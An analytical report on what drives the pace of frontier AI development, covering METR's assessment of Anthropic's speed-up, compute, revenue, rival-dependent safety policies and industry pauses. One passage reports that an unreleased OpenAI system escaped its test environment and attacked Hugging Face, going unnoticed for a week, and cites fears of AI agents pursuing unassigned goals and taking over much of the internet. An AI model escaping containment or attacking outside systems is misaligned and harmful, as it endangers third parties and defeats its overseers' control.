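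In late October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index to include more real software engineering, scientific research and private questions. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth under the old version to twelfth under the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 (祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). 祁 thinks the new tests may have revealed a gap that the old ones missed. Kimi did not get worse in October, so a chart combining the old and new rankings would misleadingly show a decline in its performance.

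### How quickly customers switch

Companies have more reason to release models often if customers leave as soon as something better appears. Segreto expects that a developer would lose revenue to its rivals within a quarter if it slowed down.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, reported in November 2026 that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most AI traffic on its service goes to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). At that rate, a model with 40% of the traffic today would have 20% in six weeks and 10% in twelve. The figures come from a vendor whose customers are software developers, who may find it easier to change models than a hospital or a bank would.

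Customers who want a new model don't necessarily want the most capable one. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reported in August that models that were not state of the art handled 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The six most popular had about 77% of the performance of the best models at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Two months later, The Information published *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. If most customers want a cheap model that is good enough, competition for them should push companies to cut prices more than to advance the frontier.

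Some customers also switch models because the developer withdraws the one they use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool, for 14 October, less than six months later. By late September, OpenAI had issued nine retirement notices for the year, covering more than 40 models and features, according to 新智元. A short half-life partly reflects how quickly developers withdraw old models, so it overstates how readily customers would leave a company that slowed down.

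## How much of the speed-up comes from AI, computing power and rivalry

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence about why AI development has sped up, because its researchers saw unpublished company data. A team equal to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

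METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

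Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers go faster. If so, a developer's speed depends partly on how much it knows about other developers' methods.

### About twice as fast

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark part of this estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

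| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main benchmark estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

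At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings almost as much progress as two years used to. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR says the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier figures are too low, the rise since then looks steeper than it was. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the speed-up.

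Part of the 1.9 may come from a single leap by Anthropic rather than a change of pace. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of models and a large improvement on the ones before. The public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and then continued at the old pace, but the unreleased models make that hard to believe, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of pace, the pace afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one.

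### Computing power

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. If a company triples its training compute in 2025 and again in 2026, the extra compute may explain much of the progress in both years, but not why progress was faster in the second year. METR could judge this because Anthropic showed it how much compute went into each part of training, though the figures are not public.

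METR's finding does not rule out changes in how a company uses its compute, such as a shift towards reinforcement learning. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small share of their spending. If a company triples its total compute in a year and raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 10%, reinforcement learning gets 30 times as much compute. Once the share is 50%, tripling the total again can provide at most six times as much, and only if the company stops all other training. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

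nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread of posts that began in 2024), suggests that reinforcement learning also explains what METR found. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. This would explain why the ECI record didn't rise faster in the first half of 2026, since a company that is catching up can go faster without moving the frontier. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

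But OpenAI's progress may have sped up a second time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. The figures measure each model's error in predicting text from OpenAI's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. The figures come from the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so a delayed benefit from reasoning models is unlikely to explain the faster fall. Larger training runs might explain it, as might better methods that OpenAI found with the help of AI.

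### METR's estimate of AI's share

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic removed METR's main reasons for its judgement from the published version, so outsiders can't assess them.

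At face value, METR's numbers put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. AI contributes about 0.7 of a point (0.8 × 0.9), and everything else contributes the remaining 0.2. If the true speed-up is only 1.4 times, AI contributes about 0.3 and everything else about 0.1.

AI therefore accounts for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace but less than 40% of the total pace (0.7 out of 1.9). More than half of the total is the pace Anthropic had before the increase, and METR did not try to explain that part.

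### Why rivalry could account for more than 0.2

Rivalry may be the reason a company automates its research, buys chips or hires more people, so subtracting AI's contribution from a speed-up could understate the effect of rivalry. Suppose that Alder, the speech-software company that competes with Birch, has increased its pace from 1 to 1.9, and that an AI assistant for its engineers accounts for 0.7 of the increase. Rivalry may have contributed more than the remaining 0.2, because Alder may have adopted the assistant to keep up with Birch.

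| What Alder would have done without Birch | Alder's pace without Birch | Rivalry effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it actually did | 1.9 | 0 |
| The same, but without the AI assistant | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Half of its original work and none of the later improvements | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In all three cases, an investigator who measured at Alder what METR measured would find a pace of 1.9, with AI responsible for about 80% of the increase. AI and rivalry can each be responsible for 80% of the same increase if the company would not have used the AI without the rival.

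Anthropic may fall between the first two rows. A company with no competitors would still want to automate research, because automation saves money and its staff enjoy the tools. But it might have done so a year later. If so, the effect of rivalry is large now and will shrink once that year has passed.

METR's comparison also isn't designed to detect the effect of rivalry. It compares Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI and Google were already competing with it. If rivalry added the same amount to Anthropic's pace in both periods, it would contribute nothing to the increase, even if that amount was large.

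METR originally planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and making models safe, which might have helped show the effect of competition. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In Gan's model, a lab that races devotes far more of its compute to capability research than one that doesn't, so this split is one of the first places to look for such an effect.

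Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was still at work when Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. A company might speed up while calling for a slowdown because it wants to go slower but fears being overtaken, or because its AI tools keep making its research faster whatever its competitors do.

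### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, a claim that METR examined in its second November publication. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From data in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

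The wording matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had.

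METR had been more critical of the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It found that a staff survey in the report was too small and too coarse to be much use in judging the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". By August, the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, so Anthropic had less evidence about the risk.

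Competitors also read these reports, and anyone who relied on the public version in August would have thought Anthropic was moving somewhat more slowly than its own data suggested. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain themselves only if they find out soon enough when a rival speeds up. A three-month delay before an outside evaluator corrects the record could be too long.

### Whether more code means more research

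Anthropic has published some evidence that AI is speeding up its work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

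Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. He stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. In his simplest model, if researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding and now produce *M* times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of

*U* = *M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

when *β* is one half. The result hardly depends on whether coding can replace other work. If it can, researchers will have moved most of their time into coding, so AI need only have made each hour of coding four or five times as productive. If it can't, they will have moved time out of coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much, and that frees a lot of time for everything else. With an eightfold increase, the two possibilities give almost the same answer.

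The quality of the code matters more. Kwa estimates that output rises 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and output then rises only 1.8 to 2.1 times.

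People also write code that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) made a related distinction by asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. If they would never have spent a week on it, AI has saved much less than a week of useful work.

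Kwa's best guess is that AI coding tools make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up by less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. He borrows a rough formula in which

speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, research goes about 1.7 times as fast when researchers are 2.5 times as productive. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research.

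Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks AI must be helping researchers much more than this. Her argument starts from effective compute, which includes gains from both bigger training runs and better methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models as how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model.

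Suppose training compute triples every year and better methods contribute another factor of three, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means two ninefold increases a year, or a factor of 81. If training compute still only triples, better methods have to contribute a factor of 27. That is three triplings instead of one, so researchers must find improvements three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding improvements, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

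She estimates that doubling progress takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times for Anthropic today, because researchers who go faster also use up the easy ideas faster. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Staff voted in the polls with emoji, and METR gave the results little weight. In the METR experiment that measured the extra code, developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's researchers put the gain at fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that even this was very unlikely if it meant that they did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

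Kwa estimates the speed of research from the amount of code, while Cotra starts from METR's doubled pace and infers how much help researchers must have had from AI. Her figure would be too high if much of the doubling came from something else.

### Research that Claude carries out

Anthropic also describes research that Claude largely did itself. Whenever it releases a model, it asks the model to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

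In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of working time and $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

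Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, shown how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The test favors Claude because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, but that can't account for the improvement between the two models.

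None of these figures measures the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of such contributions. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data to forecast that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast assumes that the trend continues through the part of the work where AI is currently weakest.

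### Revenue and computing power

Developers need money to buy computing power, and their income has been growing faster each year. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

AI companies' combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth rate rises. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and about 4.9-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total.

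| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9-fold |

The total grows faster every year because the faster-growing company makes up more and more of it. Growth in the total will level off at tenfold unless that company's growth speeds up.

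More revenue pays for more compute, which Kwa says is tripling every year. By his formula, that growth alone multiplies the effective input to research by 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 a year. If a company had eight times as much compute after two years, and AI had made its researchers 3.5 times as productive, its effective input would be 5.1 times as large. Anthropic's threshold of two covers only AI's contribution to that increase.

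Rivalry pushes spending both up and down. A company that fears being overtaken may put more of its income into chips. But competition also lowers prices, and Todd thinks competition from open models keeps them below what AI is worth to customers. A monopolist could charge more and so would have more to invest, if it chose to. When a company tells investors that it must spend heavily to keep up with rivals, it gives a motive for the spending, but that doesn't show how many chips it would have bought with the same customer demand and no rivals.

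### Acceleration with only one developer

If better AI makes AI research faster, progress can accelerate without a race. Suppose Birch has gone bankrupt and Alder works alone. Its first AI model takes 12 months to develop. Each model makes Alder's engineers 1.5 times as fast as they were with the previous one, but the next model takes more work because the easy improvements have already been made.

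| Work needed for each model, compared with the last | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.8 times as much | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

Alder speeds up only in the top row, where AI's help grows faster than the work gets harder. In the middle row AI is just as useful, but it only keeps Alder's speed constant.

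If Birch returns and competition makes Alder work 20% faster on every model, the models in the top row take 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.1 months. The fourth model arrives after 29.5 months instead of 35.4, but each model still takes 20% less time than the one before. Rivalry has made Alder faster without adding to its acceleration, as it does in Gan's model. It would add to the acceleration only if Alder and Birch kept making each other try harder.

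Waiting for computers to run experiments can weaken the feedback. If engineers' work takes up only half of the 12 months and experiments take the other half, engineers who are 1.5 times as fast save two months, compared with four if their work took up all 12. Even infinitely fast engineers would save only six. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also removed that analysis from the published version. The company has said shortages of chips or energy could stall progress, though it considers a stall unlikely.

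Cotra expects the feedback to be strong. It would produce superintelligence within a year on what she calls a naive extrapolation, which corresponds to staying in the top row for many successive models. METR's estimate covers only one year, which is too short to show whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next one more than the previous improvement did.

### A comparison that would isolate rivalry

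The ideal experiment for measuring the effect of rivalry would compare two developers with the same staff, chips, money and AI tools, only one of which had competitors. Biologists have run a similar experiment with viruses, but nobody can run one with AI developers.

An accident could provide a rough substitute. Suppose Birch loses six months because of a flood in its data centre. Alder competes directly with Birch, while a third company, Cedar, makes similar software for a market that Birch doesn't serve. Alder's progress then falls from 10 points a year to 8, and Cedar's falls from 10 to 9.5. Cedar's decline shows roughly how much Alder would have slowed anyway, for instance because chips became scarcer. Rivalry with Birch therefore probably added about 1.5 points a year to Alder's progress.

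The accident must have nothing to do with the technology. If Birch stopped because its models had become dangerous, Alder might slow down out of caution. Researchers would need to know whether Alder had been copying Birch's methods, because if it had, it would slow down for lack of ideas rather than lack of pressure. They would have to measure progress inside Alder, because it could delay a launch without slowing its research. If Alder expected Birch to recover, it might keep up its pace, and the result would then underestimate the effect of having no rivals at all.

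OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, which is the closest thing to such a comparison so far. OpenAI's pace of progress doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not visibly change for about a year afterwards. If companies responded strongly and quickly to a rival's progress, Anthropic should have sped up sooner. Perhaps it responded at once, by hiring people and ordering chips, and the results took a year to appear. Evaluators with access like METR's could check this by comparing Anthropic's budgets and hiring plans from just before and just after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

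## How AI developers respond to rivals and to calls to slow down

AI companies sometimes say, in public or in memos that reach the press, that they changed their plans because of a rival. These statements are the most direct evidence that developers respond to one another. It is harder to tell whether the responses led to better models sooner, because companies have mostly responded with products that were already nearly finished.

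### Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products. Pichai later said he hadn't declared a code red himself, although others at Google might have used the phrase. In January 2023 the newspaper described a Google presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year. Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing them and to shorten some of its reviews.

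Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out, and opened it to the public in March. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model that Google had first shown in May 2021, so Google was releasing technology it had previously held back. Siegler similarly says that Google was caught unprepared despite having developed the underlying technology.

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and Pichai said this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". A merger can speed up research as well as launches, because the teams stop duplicating each other's work and share their computing power. The merged laboratory released its first Gemini model that December. The merger is probably the best candidate for a competitive response that made development itself faster. But Pichai's announcement didn't give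 OpenAI as the reason, and nobody knows when the two laboratories would have produced a similar model separately.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and Gemini 3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

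OpenAI released neither o3-mini nor the full o3 earlier than it had planned before R1, though the o3-mini launch looks like a very quick response. On 20 December, a month before R1, Altman said that o3-mini would launch around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. The full o3 came out only in April.

OpenAI let people use o3-mini for free, as they could with R1, and in February it began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as R1 already did. These changes made OpenAI's product more attractive without making the model more capable.

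Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that on 1 December, Altman told staff in a memo that he was declaring a code red to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

The Verge had reported that OpenAI brought this launch forward from later in December, and the Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for launching that week. She also said the model had been in development for many months, so most of the work came before Gemini 3.

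The memo is still good evidence that OpenAI was responding to a rival, because Altman wrote it for his own staff and used it to set aside other projects. But moving people between projects doesn't necessarily make a company faster overall. If 100 engineers leave the advertising team to work on ChatGPT, ChatGPT improves sooner but the advertising arrives later.

In September 2026, when four companies released models within three days, Altman attributed the faster pace partly to the end of the summer holidays and didn't name a rival. Others gave commercial reasons. According to IT之家, Ahmed Abbasi of Notre Dame said developers were competing for a share of customers' budgets, so they kept reminding customers that they were innovating at least as fast as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, and private investors valued each at nearly $1 trillion. Zhen Lu, who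 runs the start-up Runpod, thought there was so much hype in the industry that companies had to keep attracting attention.

A company that wants attention can time a model announcement more easily than a research discovery. Noah Faro of Farsight said that most of that week's releases, apart from GPT-6 Astra, were updates to existing models.

### Less time for safety testing

Developers can also release a model sooner by testing it for less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had only days to look for dangers in new models, compared with several months before. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

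The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and was confident in its methods. Both explanations may be true, since a company under pressure has more reason to automate. METR also noted that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release.

Shorter testing means every later model comes out sooner, but it doesn't by itself make the models improve faster. Suppose a company finishes training a model every January and July and tests each for six months before releasing it. If the company cuts testing to a week, each model comes out almost six months earlier, but new models still come out six months apart.

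The only exception is July, when the last model with long testing and the first with short testing both come out, which would look like a burst of releases. Progress inside the company might not change at all, because its researchers can use a new model before the public can.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. According to OpenAI, a model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and slowed Astra's development. OpenAI released the model 27 days later.

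OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If total computing power is fixed, a research team that could previously run 100 experiments with these models can now run about 83.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers have published policies describing the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. In several of these policies, the precautions depend on what other companies do.

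The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as hacking. For models with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. But the company may relax its requirements if a rival develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

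The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. If criminals can already use one company's model to break into banks, locking down another company's model does much less to protect the banks. This argument is fairly convincing for misuse, but less so for the danger that developers lose control of their systems, because each new system might bring a separate chance of disaster.

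The condition that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's may also do little to keep standards high. Suppose two careful companies rate 9 out of 10 for their safeguards, and a careless third releases an equally capable model with a rating of 2. Both careful companies could drop to 3 and still have stronger safeguards than the third. The requirement to avoid adding to the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that requirement.

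Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar exception in a footnote. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense to commit to this alone while competitors pressed ahead. According to Time, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic clearly gave its rivals as the reason for the change, although the change concerns what it would do in future rather than how fast it was already developing models.

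Google DeepMind said in its revised policy of February 2025 that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's policy of the same month based its limits on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that test, a model could become acceptable because a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

These clauses show that companies expect to respond to each other, but not how often they do. A company might never use its exception, or might quietly relax its precautions without one. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down with Astra, as its framework required. It also said it would revise the framework to cover more of the training process.

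### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's slowdown followed an accident in July. During a test of its hacking ability, one of the company's unreleased systems broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. They had tools that could have detected the attack, but they had underestimated the system and hadn't used the tools.

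OpenAI and Anthropic have since acknowledged several pauses and delays.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July accident | OpenAI | Research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Until it had secured each project |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
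| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". 杨 reported that the company also moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to safety work, and that Altman said getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. ABC News also covered the pause in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

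Anyone watching only OpenAI's releases would hardly have noticed its two-week pause in frontier model training. Altman said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Astra came out 16 days after OpenAI announced the pause. Judging the pace of research by launch dates can therefore miss a slowdown or exaggerate a speed-up.

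Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, from November to January. He wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No accident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

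Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks would be almost half its lead. The industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points every six weeks. Models that set a new record since GPT-5 have raised the best score by about that much on average.

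The next model may arrive less than six weeks late, though. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay, and by January it may have more chips for the new one. Its February policy also didn't clearly require a delay this long, unless the company considered itself the leader.

### Whether safety was the real reason

Outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a pause for other reasons. Some online commenters that 刘 quotes suspected marketing, and one wondered whether companies would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Siegler lists other cynical explanations. The leading companies might want to keep competitors from following them, cut their spending before selling shares, or make up for a shortage of computing power.

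The last of these explanations has some support. In September, heavy demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing a training run costs a company less if it can use the same chips to serve waiting customers. But this shortage appeared after Astra's release, so it doesn't explain the August pause very well.

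OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hurry. 刘 reports that its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI's decision to stop training that month suggests that it probably cared about more than catching up, although it may have wanted an excuse to give its shareholders.

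OpenAI's pause is a little like the flood at Birch's data centre, so it might have shown how much rivalry matters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two weeks after OpenAI announced the pause, and in its assessment METR found no sign by October that Anthropic had slowed down. But the pause was short, and it was caused by a danger that every company shared, so if Anthropic had slowed down, the reason could have been either less pressure or more caution.

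### Asking everyone to slow down

Within a few weeks, the leaders of both companies were asking for a slowdown that would include their rivals. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged the industry to slow down voluntarily. Three days later Axios published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, though Siddiqui notes that the companies might struggle to agree.

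On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he said showed how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

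Amodei had thought that earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress
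- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't require one. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. This suggests that he would have preferred to go more slowly if others did too, which is evidence for a rivalry effect, but it doesn't show how much more slowly.

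Other company leaders soon supported him, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman said that emphasizing safety more would have a downside but would be worth it to keep people's confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

AI developers can agree in public more easily than they can agree on terms. Competition law generally forbids rival companies from jointly limiting their output, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. On 29 September, five developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They accepted safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the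 pace of development.

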